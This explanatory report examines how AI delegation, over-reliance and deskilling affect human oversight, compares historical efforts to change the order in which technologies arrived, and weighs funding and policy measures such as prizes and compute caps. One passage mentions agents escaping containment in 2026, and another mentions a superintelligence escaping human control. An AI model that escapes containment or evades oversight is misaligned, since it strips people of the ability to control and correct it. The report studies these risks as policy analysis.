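### Delegation and collaboration in practice

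Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most detailed figures on how people use AI. Its Economic Index classifies a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user works on it with Claude, asks for feedback or learns something. Anthropic (2026) gives these shares for its chat service, Claude.ai, over 2025. The last column shows the most complete form of delegation, in which the user gives an instruction and Claude does the rest.

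| Month | Augmentation | Automation | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Augmentation reached 53% in February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, so collaboration in chat has held steady at about half. But companies that build Claude into their own software delegate much more. Anthropic classified 77% of their use as automation in September 2025, though Anthropic (2026) reported that this share had fallen sharply by February 2026.

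The newest edition (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, gives no overall share but explains why the chat figures may mislead. People are moving work to agent products such as Claude Code, where they delegate more. In the median chat that produced a blog post, the user and Claude went back and forth 13 times, while in Claude Code the user typed a single request. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides by itself, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than chat on average, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work.

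Total delegation can grow even if the delegation rate for each product stays the same. As a made-up example, suppose people delegate 45% of their chats and 80% of their agent sessions. If agent sessions grow from 10% to 50% of all sessions, total delegation rises from 48.5% to 62.5%.

In the March edition, people who had used Claude for at least six months collaborated with it more than newcomers did, so experience does not always lead people to delegate more. They were also about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed at comparable tasks. This is only weak evidence that collaboration works better, because Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and people who had failed may have stopped using it.

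Anthropic's staff may show where delegating work to AI leads. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Agents spent about 80% of each session waiting for a person (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). This waiting creates the pressure to remove human review that Gwern described, although the company loses less time than the 80% figure suggests, because employees can run many sessions at once.

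Reading everything their agents write would take even non-technical staff half the working week. They now spend more of their time managing agents, and managers look for judgment more than technical skill in new employees. Junior people make up 9% of new technical hires, down from 27%. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, similarly found few layoffs but less hiring. If companies stop training beginners, they may eventually run short of experienced people who can supervise agents.

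### Over-reliance and lost skills

People often accept bad advice from AI even when they could have done better alone. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI. One group got ordinary chatbot advice, and the other got advice with deliberate mistakes in half the cases. The second group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the first, so training had not taught the doctors to spot the mistakes reliably.

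Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that people need to notice its mistakes. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22% afterward. The study was not randomized, so other changes at the centers may explain part of the drop.

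Randomized trials with learners had similar results. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those given AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those without it, and did not finish the work significantly faster. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI help with mathematics on nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice, but once it was taken away they did 17% worse than students who had never had AI help. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

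By contrast, 68% of the people in Anthropic's June survey said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most to it were as likely as anyone else to say this. Anthropic points out that people can report learning more while their skills decline. The programmers METR studied thought they were faster when they were slower, which is a good reason to trust the trials over the survey.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make these problems worse. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it asks for permission so often that users get tired and approve requests without much thought. Because users no longer do the work, they gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called this an "irony of automation", in which the operator of a reliable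 machine gets little practice but is expected to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues add that because developers train models partly on people's reactions, users who carelessly approve flawed work may teach future models to produce more of it. Their August 2026 paper is an argument based on earlier research and does not measure how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills. But the trials with doctors, programmers and students support the main steps of the argument.

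The paper recommends that developers make agents pause at important moments and help users understand what has happened so far. It also recommends that employers rotate supervisors, teach them to recognize fatigue and give them regular practice at the work itself. Airlines already do some of this. Since 2013, American regulators have encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, so that pilots can still do it when the autopilot fails. Airlines have good reason to pay for that practice, because the skill may prevent a crash. A company whose agents write marketing reports has much less reason to, and could decide that accepting occasional mistakes is cheaper.

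## Has anyone changed the order in which technologies arrived?

Governments, funders and scientists have changed the order in which technologies arrived, but usually only by years or a couple of decades. They mostly succeeded where buyers could switch to something nearly as good. Clean energy is the best-documented case. The two cases closest to augmentation are less encouraging. In computing, tools that help people think arrived long before capable AI, but mainly because AI turned out to be harder to build. In machine tools, governments funded the method that left less of the work to the worker.

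### The determinist view

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues that nobody can really choose between building agents and building tools that assist people. Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes its claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" regardless. Mechanize points out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency and tax officials. It also argues that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. It estimates that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

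Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, and that the Incas loaded cargo onto llamas instead of having them pull it. These examples show that a society can leave a useful idea unused for centuries, but they are weaker evidence about a modern economy, where thousands of companies look for anything their rivals have overlooked.

Prerequisites partly determine the order in which technologies arrive. Nobody could have built a language model before the computer. But embryo selection and chatbots don't depend on each other, so prerequisites don't determine which comes first.

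Mechanize also makes a narrower claim, that countries could restrain nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, but could not do without nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Drago objects that this claim can never be proved wrong, because people can always say afterward that a restrained technology offered no decisive advantage. The objection no longer holds if someone measures in advance how easily buyers can switch to a substitute, and economists have a theory for making predictions from that measurement.

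### Dafoe on competition

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to work out when determinism is true. He argued that military and economic competition can push societies onto a path that none of them chose. A country that becomes richer or stronger by adopting a technology can conquer its neighbors, outsell them or frighten them into copying it. Over centuries and across the world, the technologies that survive are therefore mostly those that help societies compete. People have much more freedom to choose within one company or one decade.

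Japan shows how much technological development depends on outside pressure. After the Tokugawa shoguns ended the country's civil wars in the early seventeenth century, Japanese gunmakers had few customers, and their guns barely improved for two hundred years. American warships arrived in 1853, and within about fifty years Japan had a modern navy that defeated Russia's.

By Dafoe's account, it is hard to change when autonomous AI arrives relative to other technologies, because it promises both wealth and military power. In a market, however, the effect of competition depends on what customers want. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* examined 8,562 car-industry firms that patented in 42 countries between 1998 and 2012. Firms whose customers cared more about the environment were more likely to develop clean technology, and competition strengthened the effect. Public values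 have less influence on a military race because armies have no such customers.

### How prices and past research direct invention

Directed technical change is the economic theory of how prices, subsidies and past research determine which technologies inventors work on. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied it to clean and dirty energy. In simplified form,

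profit from clean research / profit from dirty research = relative price × relative market size × relative past knowledge.

Suppose clean energy sells for the same price as dirty energy but has a quarter of the market size and half as much accumulated knowledge. Clean research then earns 1 × ¼ × ½, or one-eighth, of what dirty research earns. Inventors therefore choose dirty research, which widens the knowledge gap and gives the next inventor more reason to choose it too.

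A government can break this cycle with a tax on dirty energy or a subsidy for clean research. Once clean energy has caught up in market size and knowledge, inventors choose to work on it without government help, so a temporary policy can have a permanent effect. But this works only if clean and dirty energy are close substitutes. If buyers needed both, cheaper clean energy would also increase demand for dirty energy. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that delay is costly, because knowledge about dirty energy keeps growing.

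In a model with two groups of countries, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation by one group alone may be enough to prevent an environmental disaster, again if the clean and dirty technologies are close substitutes. The other group eventually switches because the clean technology has become better, which is encouraging for anyone who worries about rivals.

### Fuel prices and car patents

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tested the theory on 3,412 firms and individual inventors in the car industry. It counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, it used only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States.

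Fuel prices often rise everywhere at once, along with many other things that might influence inventors, so the researchers calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, based on where it had sought patents before 1986. If a firm had filed 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American prices counted twice as much as German ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. Because fuel taxes differ between countries, two firms could face different prices in the same year.

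The table shows roughly how a firm's yearly patents changed when each influence was 10% higher.

| Influence | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | +10% | −6% |
| The firm's own past clean research | +3% | No clear effect |
| The firm's own past dirty research | +1% | +6% |
| Other firms' clean research nearby | +3% | −1% |
| Other firms' dirty research nearby | −2% | +2% |

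Prices matter, but so does a firm's history. A firm that has spent decades on combustion engines has engineers, suppliers and unfinished ideas that make its next engine patent easier.

In the 1980s the industry filed one clean patent for every ten dirty ones, and by 2005 it filed six. By the table's estimates, a 40% rise in fuel prices would have increased clean patents by about 39% and cut dirty ones by about 17%, making the yearly numbers almost equal. The stock of knowledge changes much more slowly. In the researchers' simulation, a permanent 40% rise in fuel prices worldwide in 2005 let clean knowledge overtake dirty knowledge after 15 years. At 2005 prices, that would not have happened until well after 2030.

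Past research also makes a successful policy stronger, because early clean inventions make later ones easier. When the researchers removed this benefit by holding the stocks of knowledge fixed, the same price rise had much less effect.

Government research subsidies had no measurable effect on clean patents. Aghion and colleagues explain that most of the money went to energy efficiency. Firms exposed to larger subsidies filed more patents on efficient combustion engines, so the subsidies seem to have influenced inventors but kept them working on the dominant technology. A funder who wants AI that advises people could make the same mistake by paying for better assistants that companies then turn into agents.

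The evidence is good but not perfect. Higher fuel prices reduced dirty patents under all three of the researchers' statistical methods, but under one of them the effect on clean patents was small and could have been zero. Another check supports the main result. Higher electricity prices went with fewer clean patents, which would be odd if growing concern about the climate explained both fuel prices and clean inventions. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews other research and finds ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices.

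Patents also measure what firms invent rather than what people drive. No coalition of governments raised fuel prices by 40% worldwide. Electric cars spread instead with the help of Chinese subsidies, Californian sales quotas and cheaper batteries, and by 2024 more than one in five new cars sold worldwide was electric or a plug-in hybrid.

### The fall in solar costs

Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for decades solar power made sense only on satellites and in places far from power lines. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) reports that a solar module cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars.

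Since the 1970s, the cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total installations have doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the cost by nearly nine-tenths (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), but they also require about a thousand times as many panels. So someone has to buy many panels while they are still too expensive, and governments supported those purchases. Japan subsidized rooftop panels from 1994, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity for twenty years.

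Kavlak and colleagues found that public and private research contributed most to the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012. After 2001, larger factories became almost as important, as the output of a typical plant grew from about 13 megawatts of panels a year to 1,000. Policies that created a market deserve much of the credit for both, because companies would not have paid for the research or the factories without expecting customers.

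SolarQuarter (2026) reports that electricity from new solar plants cost $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, 89% less than in 2010. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) report in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* that more than 90% of that year's new large renewable projects produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. The price of solar power is now leveling off.

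Without these policies, demand from satellites, pocket calculators and remote villages would probably have supported slow progress, and cheap solar power might have arrived decades later. Even with them, cheap solar power took about forty years from the oil crises of the 1970s, when governments began to fund solar research seriously. By then fossil fuels had already done a lot of damage. Sandbrink and colleagues argued in 2022 that changing the timing of technologies can still help late in the spread of a harmful one. This is true of carbon emissions, because every ton avoided reduces the harm, but it would not be true of a superintelligence that had already escaped human control.

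### Refrigerants, reactors, stem cells and cloning

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation seemed likely again. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and rich countries had almost entirely stopped producing CFCs by 1996. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA modeled a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. Many of the first substitutes, however, were strong greenhouse gases.

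Nuclear power shows that a funder can change the order by accident. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that reactors cooled by ordinary water came to dominate because the US Navy wanted a compact engine for submarines. When the American government hurried to build a civilian plant in the 1950s, engineers knew the naval design best. Subsidies and early orders then gave it a further advantage. About fifteen years of early support made the design dominant for more than half a century, and more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors now use ordinary water. Cowan thought that a rival design might have been better with equal experience, but Britain's long and expensive experience with gas-cooled reactors gives reason to doubt this.

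In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on stem cells from human embryos. Five years later Shinya Yamanaka in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells by activating four genes, and in 2007 his laboratory and another did the same with human cells. The limits gave researchers a reason to look for a method that did not destroy embryos. But Yamanaka chose many of his 24 candidate genes because they were active in embryonic stem cells, so a complete ban on embryo research might have delayed the discovery. It might have come at about the same time without any limits.

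Human cloning is the clearest case of restraint. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, yet nobody has verifiably produced a cloned child. Bans and professional disapproval probably prevented some attempts. People also gave up little by not cloning, because infertile couples had other options and the technique was unreliable, with Dolly the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. Supporters of a moratorium on heritable genome editing hope for similar restraint, though demand for editing may be greater.

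### How one agency funded both augmentation and AI

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued for putting augmentation first. He had tracked his own working day and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went to getting ready to think, for example by plotting graphs to compare them. An interactive computer would do those chores while he chose the questions and judged the answers.

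Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last forever, because he thought machines would probably outthink people in the distant future. He cited an estimate that AI would not solve problems of military importance by itself until 1980, which would leave perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. He added that the period of use might instead last ten years or five hundred, and he expected it to be the most creative time in human history. It resembles what Kulveit later called a cyborg period.

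In 1962 Licklider became head of the computing office at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department. He had about $10 million a year and a lot of freedom in how to spend it. In 1963 the agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about $2.2 million for Project MAC, which built a system that let many people use one computer at once. The project also included Marvin Minsky's AI group. ARPA also supported John McCarthy's AI laboratory at Stanford and AI research at Carnegie.

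ARPA paid for Douglas Engelbart's work at the Stanford Research Institute, a few miles from McCarthy. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Engelbart imagined an architect designing a building on a screen while a computer tracks every measurement and shows the effects of each change. He wanted to help people deal with complex, urgent problems. His team used its own tools every day to build better ones, a method he called "bootstrapping".

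In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the results to about a thousand computer specialists in San Francisco. In 90 minutes he used a mouse, followed links between documents, and edited a text with a colleague about thirty miles away, whom the audience could see on the screen. Most computer users at the time gave the computer a stack of punched cards and waited for the printout.

Both lines of research later lost support. From 1969 Congress required the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military use, and in the early 1970s the agency cut AI projects whose researchers had promised too much. It also stopped funding Engelbart's laboratory, which was sold in the late 1970s. By then several of his researchers had moved to Xerox, whose designs influenced Apple's 1984 Macintosh.

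Augmentation therefore came first, by about thirty or forty years. ARPA's patient funding probably brought interactive computing forward, perhaps by five to ten years, since other groups were already working on it. But the agency did not hold AI back to do so, and more money would hardly have produced capable AI in the 1970s. If Mechanize is right about computing power, a model like GPT-4 could not have been built until around 2020. Augmentation came first mainly because it was the easier problem.

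The two fields also helped each other. Some of the best tools for augmentation came from people who wanted to build thinking machines. For example, McCarthy, an AI researcher, proposed in 1959 that many people should share one computer. Sixty years of successful augmentation also helped autonomous AI arrive. ARPA's computer network grew into the internet, which supplied the training text for language models, and demand for computer graphics produced the chips used to train them. This may be the largest example of technology coupling in the field's history.

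The public also got less than Engelbart had wanted. He expected people to train for months, as a violinist does, and designed a five-key device for typing with one hand. Companies sold the parts that a beginner could learn to use in an afternoon. Customers decide what a tool is for, even when a funder has made it arrive sooner.

### Numerical control and the machinist's skill

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble describes a case in which automation beat augmentation. After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways to automate the machine tools that cut metal parts.

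In record-playback, which General Electric developed in 1946 and 1947, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape. The machine then repeated them, so the method depended on the machinist's skill and multiplied it. To make a hundred brackets, the machinist would cut one and the machine the other ninety-nine.

In numerical control, a programmer in an office described the part in numbers and calculated the path of the cutting tool. A punched tape carried the instructions to the machine, and the worker on the shop floor loaded the metal and watched for trouble. The US Air Force funded the idea from 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a working machine in 1952. Few companies wanted to buy one. The Air Force then paid to install more than a hundred machines in its aircraft suppliers' factories. Noble estimates that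 the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959.

Noble argues that technical merit alone did not decide which method won. Managers liked numerical control because it moved decisions from unionized machinists to the office, engineers liked its mathematical elegance, and the Air Force could ignore the cost. The programming system the Air Force supported needed large computers, which small workshops could not afford. Record-playback, which might have suited those workshops, received little further development.

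Noble's critics think he underrates the technical reasons for choosing numerical control. A recording can only reproduce what a person's hands can do, and the Air Force needed curved aircraft parts that no machinist could cut accurately. Any change to the design also meant making a new recording, whereas a programmer could change a few numbers. A company could choose numerical control for these reasons without wanting to control its workers. Later events also complicate the claim that the technology took skill away from machinists. From the 1970s, small, cheap computers could be attached to the machines, which allowed machinists to write or correct the programs. In surveys in the 1980s, Maryellen Kelley found that machinists did so in many American plants.

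The critics are probably right about aircraft parts. Noble's argument is more convincing for simple parts in small workshops, where record-playback could have worked but nobody paid to improve it. Without the Air Force, numerical control would probably have spread more slowly until cheap computers arrived, and the two methods might have coexisted for twenty years. This conclusion depends more on the money than on managers' motives. One large buyer with demanding requirements paid for the early, expensive machines, as Germany later did for solar panels, and that was enough to favor the method that relied less on the worker.

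### The cases compared

The last column is a judgment, since nobody can rerun history.

| Case | Lever | What changed | Time taken | What would probably have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Research money, subsidies and guaranteed prices | Cheap solar power came earlier | About 40 years | Cheap solar power decades later |
| CFC substitutes | Treaty | Substitutes replaced CFCs | 9 years in rich countries | A slower switch and severe ozone loss |
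| Light-water reactors | Naval orders and subsidies | One design overtook the others | About 15 years | Several designs in use for longer |
| Reprogrammed stem cells | Limits on embryo research | More interest in a substitute | 5 to 6 years | The same discovery, perhaps a little later |
| Human cloning | Bans and professional disapproval | No verified birth | Nearly 30 years so far | A few attempts, with many failures |
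| Interactive computing | Patient military research money | Personal computing came earlier | About 20 years | The same order, 5 to 10 years later |
| Numerical control | Military research money and purchases | Automation overtook record-playback | About 25 years | Both methods in use until the 1970s |

### How far augmentation and AI meet the same conditions

Most of the successful efforts had a close substitute for the technology they displaced. Solar panels, for example, supply the same electricity as coal. AI that advises people can replace an AI agent in some work, such as checking a contract, but it is a poor substitute where customers are paying to avoid doing the work themselves. Genetic enhancement is not a substitute for an agent, because a company would have to wait twenty years for a more intelligent employee.

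Advisory AI also differs from clean cars in how it uses past research. Electric motors and combustion engines rely on different knowledge, so each clean invention helps clean cars stay ahead. Advisers and agents usually run on the same models, so their relative past knowledge in the formula above is close to 1. Advisory AI therefore has no large deficit to make up, but it can't build a lasting lead either, so a subsidy might have to continue indefinitely. Scientist AI could be an exception, because it needs its own training method and would accumulate its own knowledge.

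The ozone treaty was easier to negotiate and enforce because there were few producers. Frontier AI has this advantage for now, since only a handful of companies can train the most capable models and one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips. But anyone can make a finished model into an agent, as shown by the short program that turned answers into actions.

Visible harm also helped, because scientists could measure the hole in the ozone layer and people understood the danger to their skin. The worst harm that critics expect from autonomous AI has not happened, and if it did, it might leave no time to respond. Smaller incidents, such as agents escaping containment in 2026, could prompt action as the ozone hole did, if people agree on what they mean.

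Public money mattered in solar power and computing, where governments paid for years before anyone made a profit. It also helped numerical control beat record-playback in machine tools, so the effect depends on what the funder wants. ARPA never had to compete with private investment as large as autonomous AI already has. Brain implants and laboratory-grown eggs depend on much smaller sums.

Drago thinks it is still possible to act. He expects people whose jobs are at risk to pay for tools that keep them competitive, which would create a market for augmentation as pollution did for clean energy. He warns that this market is strongest while ordinary people still earn wages. If automation takes too many jobs first, they will have less to spend on augmentation, which could become too expensive to compete. This agrees with what Acemoglu and colleagues found about the cost of delay.

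The history of cloning suggests that politics may slow strong genetic augmentation more than it slows AI, unless someone deliberately works to prevent this. Reproductive technology is among the easiest technologies to hold back because it has few military uses, faces widespread moral objections and needs clinics that governments can inspect, whereas autonomous AI is among the hardest, for the reasons Dafoe gives.

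### Bias in the choice of cases

People who believe that governments can steer technology tend to cite solar power and the ozone treaty. They less often mention Japan's Fifth Generation project, which spent about $400 million between 1982 and 1992 on a new kind of computer for AI that failed commercially, or the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly expanded its own program. *Risk-sensitive innovation* concludes that intervening in the timing of technologies is "sometimes viable". A handful of successes is enough to establish that, but not to show how often such efforts work. If 10 out of 100 attempts succeeded, a report that cited only those 10 would leave out the 90 failures.

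Determinists have the opposite problem, because the historical record makes invention look more inevitable than it was. Historians notice when two people invent the telephone at almost the same time, but a possible invention that nobody made usually leaves them nothing to notice.

The cases here were also chosen for their lessons, not at random. A fairer test would start with a complete list, such as every program ARPA funded in the 1960s or every technology a national government tried to restrict after 1970. Researchers would write down what each effort was meant to achieve before looking at what happened. They would also have to estimate what would have happened without it, perhaps by comparing countries that adopted a policy with similar ones that did not, as Aghion and colleagues did with fuel taxes. Such a study could give a funder a rough success rate, but it would still include few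 technologies as valuable to both companies and armies as autonomous AI. The closest one, nuclear weapons, spread to nine countries despite decades of effort to stop them.

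## Which funding and policy measures could favor augmentation now?

The easiest measures to start now are paying for AI tools that advise people and funding the neglected steps in reproductive genetics, because one government or donor can do either alone. Neither would slow autonomous AI much. Licensing, strict liability and limits on computing power might slow it more, but governments would have to impose them on companies that are racing one another, while the United States and China also compete.

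### Spending on AI and on augmentation

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026), nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026). Some of the money goes to ordinary cloud services and, at Amazon, warehouses, but Fortune (2026) reported in February that the companies were concentrating it on computing power for AI.

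Brain-computer interfaces are having their best year ever for funding. Developers had raised more than $1 billion by September, compared with about $1.56 billion in the previous four years combined, according to PitchBook data cited by the Financial Times reporters بيل, بوت and كوكَسون (2026) in *تدفق الاستثمارات على شريحة «قراءة الأفكار»*. The rounds listed in PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) add up to about $1.8 billion by late November, while the four technology companies spend about $2 billion a day.

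Nobody publishes a funding total for reproductive genetics. Preventive, a company that wants to edit embryos, raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including Sam Altman, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026). Funding for decision support research is also hard to count, because companies build much of it into ordinary products. Canada and Germany have offered LawZero C$300 million (about US$215 million), one of the largest public commitments to AI that only advises.

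| Field or project | Latest figure | What another $100 million would add |
|---|---|---|
| Capital investment by four technology companies | About $730 billion in 2026 | 0.014% |
| Brain-computer interfaces | About $1.8 billion raised in 2026 | 6% |
| LawZero's Scientist AI | Up to $215 million promised | 47% |
| Preventive's embryo editing | Nearly $30 million raised in 2025 | More than 300% |

The table mixes a year's spending with sums that companies will spend over several years, so it shows only rough proportions. More money brings diminishing returns. If progress grew with the square root of spending, doubling a field's budget would speed it up by 41%. Under the same assumption, another $100 million would speed up work on brain interfaces by about 3% and AI by less than 0.01%. A donor can therefore change the pace of a small field, but only if the field is short of money.

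### Is money what limits the small fields?

*A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* calls deliberate efforts to speed up genetic amplification "very neglected", which matters because the first funders of a field can choose its best projects. The project has an interest in saying this because it is seeking donations, but funding for this work is certainly small. In 2026 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered $2 million to $4 million for research on human self-enhancement through a grant round run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which describes enhancement as another way for people to keep pace with AI.

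TsviBT is one of the people who recommend which projects Tallinn should support. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, TsviBT (2026) advises looking for gaps between fields that are already advancing. For example, medical research already pays for better gene editors and cheaper DNA sequencing, but few laboratories work on moving a chosen chromosome between cells, which chromosome selection would require. A small grant could help a lot there because others have paid for the rest of the method.

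He is less hopeful about brain interfaces. He says he does not know how to speed them up, because he sees no clear scientific route to a much larger number of connections, and it is unclear how more connections would make someone much more intelligent. Funding could still pay people to look for such a route.

Lack of money is only one reason augmentation companies fail. Bootstrap Bio, which wanted to edit embryos, closed in late 2025 because it could not raise more money. Manhattan Genomics broke up after its founders disagreed about where to operate, and it returned its investors' money. Neither company had announced a scientific breakthrough.

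A field can also attract a lot of money while some of its projects lack funding. Brain-interface companies took 76% of the money invested in neurotechnology over a recent period but made only 36% of the deals, according to Neurotech Reports' *Funding outlook for neurotech startups moves to extremes*. Neuralink's $650 million round in 2025 alone accounted for 32%. A donor with $3 million would add almost nothing to Neuralink's funding but could support a small laboratory for several years while it tests an unusual idea.

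AI developers also fund augmentation, which complicates the idea that the field is separate and neglected. OpenAI invested in Merge Labs and plans to work with it on AI models that interpret brain signals, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The investment brings money and expertise, but it could also give a developer of autonomous AI influence over a technology meant to help people keep up with such AI.

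### Public research programs

Governments could pay for the research that investors avoid because it takes too long or has no obvious customers. The United States has instead cut the budget of its BRAIN Initiative, which develops tools for recording and changing brain activity, from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025.

The Washington think tank IFP takes Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine program, as its model. The government promised to buy vaccines, coordinated its agencies and simplified regulation, and a vaccine was ready in nine months. Keep The Future Human similarly proposes an "Apollo project" for AI that people can control. The project would develop security features for chips, mathematical proofs that an off switch works, and software without exploitable flaws.

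Warp Speed had advantages that augmentation lacks. Scientists had worked on the vaccine technology for decades, and a trial could show within months whether a vaccine prevented illness. Tools that check evidence or find software flaws come close to meeting those conditions, but strong genetic amplification does not, because nobody can test the result until the children are much older.

Slow administration could waste much of the money's value. IFP reports that American scientists can wait up to 20 months for a grant and that research project leaders spend almost half their time on grant paperwork. The Survival and Flourishing Fund usually pays its first, smaller grants within a month of approving them. If a tool has to be ready before a critical period three years away, a 20-month wait uses more than half the time.

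Opening government data to researchers may be cheaper than funding a large program. For example, a health ministry could release anonymized records of past medicine shortages to help developers build a better forecasting tool. IFP also warns against paying too early for work that AI will soon make much cheaper, such as proving that old software is secure. Governments could prepare the procurement rules while they wait, since these often take longer to develop than the software.

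Recipients can defeat a program's purpose without breaking its rules, for example by turning a subsidized assistant into an agent. Requiring recipients to publish the data and tests they create would at least help others develop advisory tools.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

Funders pay for effort when they give grants, but only for results when they offer prizes or purchase commitments. In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that does not yet exist. Suppose a government promises $200 million for access to a tool that forecasts medicine shortages to a stated accuracy, and pays nothing if every company fails to build one. A company thinks it could build the tool for $60 million and has an even chance of succeeding. Its expected income is $100 million, which exceeds the cost, so the attempt is worthwhile.

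The government has to make its promise before a company starts work, because once the company has spent its $60 million, a government that is the only buyer could offer just enough to cover the cost of running the tool. Companies that foresee this will not start work.

Five countries and the Gates Foundation made an advance market commitment in 2009, setting aside $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that it had led to three vaccines, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The commitment probably did more to expand production than to prompt new research, because two of the vaccines were nearly ready when it began.

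In 2025 the US Defense Department's research agency awarded $8.5 million in prizes for defensive AI to three teams whose systems found and repaired flaws in widely used software.

Companies may build a tool that passes the buyer's test but is useless in practice. This is unusually easy to guard against in forecasting, because the buyer can ask about events that have not happened yet, so nobody can train a model on the answers. Success is harder to define for a negotiation tool, since a treaty may succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the software. For brain interfaces, a buyer could pay for each paralyzed patient who still communicates at a given speed after two years. For reproductive genetics, a payment that depended on adult IQ would come too late to motivate anyone, so a buyer would have to reward an earlier step, such as the birth of healthy monkeys from laboratory-grown eggs.

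### Faster medical approval

Regulators decide how quickly an implant or reproductive treatment can reach people. The FDA gives some brain interfaces, including Neuralink's, "breakthrough" status, which lets a company agree on trial details with officials early. Executives find the FDA more flexible than European regulators, according to بيل and colleagues. The German company CorTec chose two American hospitals for its first trials.

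The benefits for augmentation are indirect. Regulators compare a device's risks with its medical benefits, and a healthy person has no disease for it to treat. But once the FDA has approved a device for one purpose, American doctors may generally use it for another. A few could give a healthy client an implant that was approved to treat paralysis. Approval for patients could therefore lead to enhancement before anyone has tested whether the device is safe or useful for healthy people.

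Faster review would help most if regulators cut waiting times without lowering evidence requirements. A device that injured healthy users could set back the whole field, including medical uses. Reproductive genetics has a different problem in the United States, where Congress bars the FDA from considering trials of embryo editing.

### Aguirre's compute caps

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments limit the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. Companies would first measure and report the total computation in standard units, and inspectors would verify the figures. Legal limits would follow, backed by security features inside the chips, like those that let an owner lock a stolen phone. A cap on training would limit how capable a system could become, and a cap on operation would limit how fast it could work.

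He thinks this is enforceable because only a handful of companies make specialized AI chips. The countries where those companies operate would have to act together, since chips sold without the security features would undermine the system everywhere.

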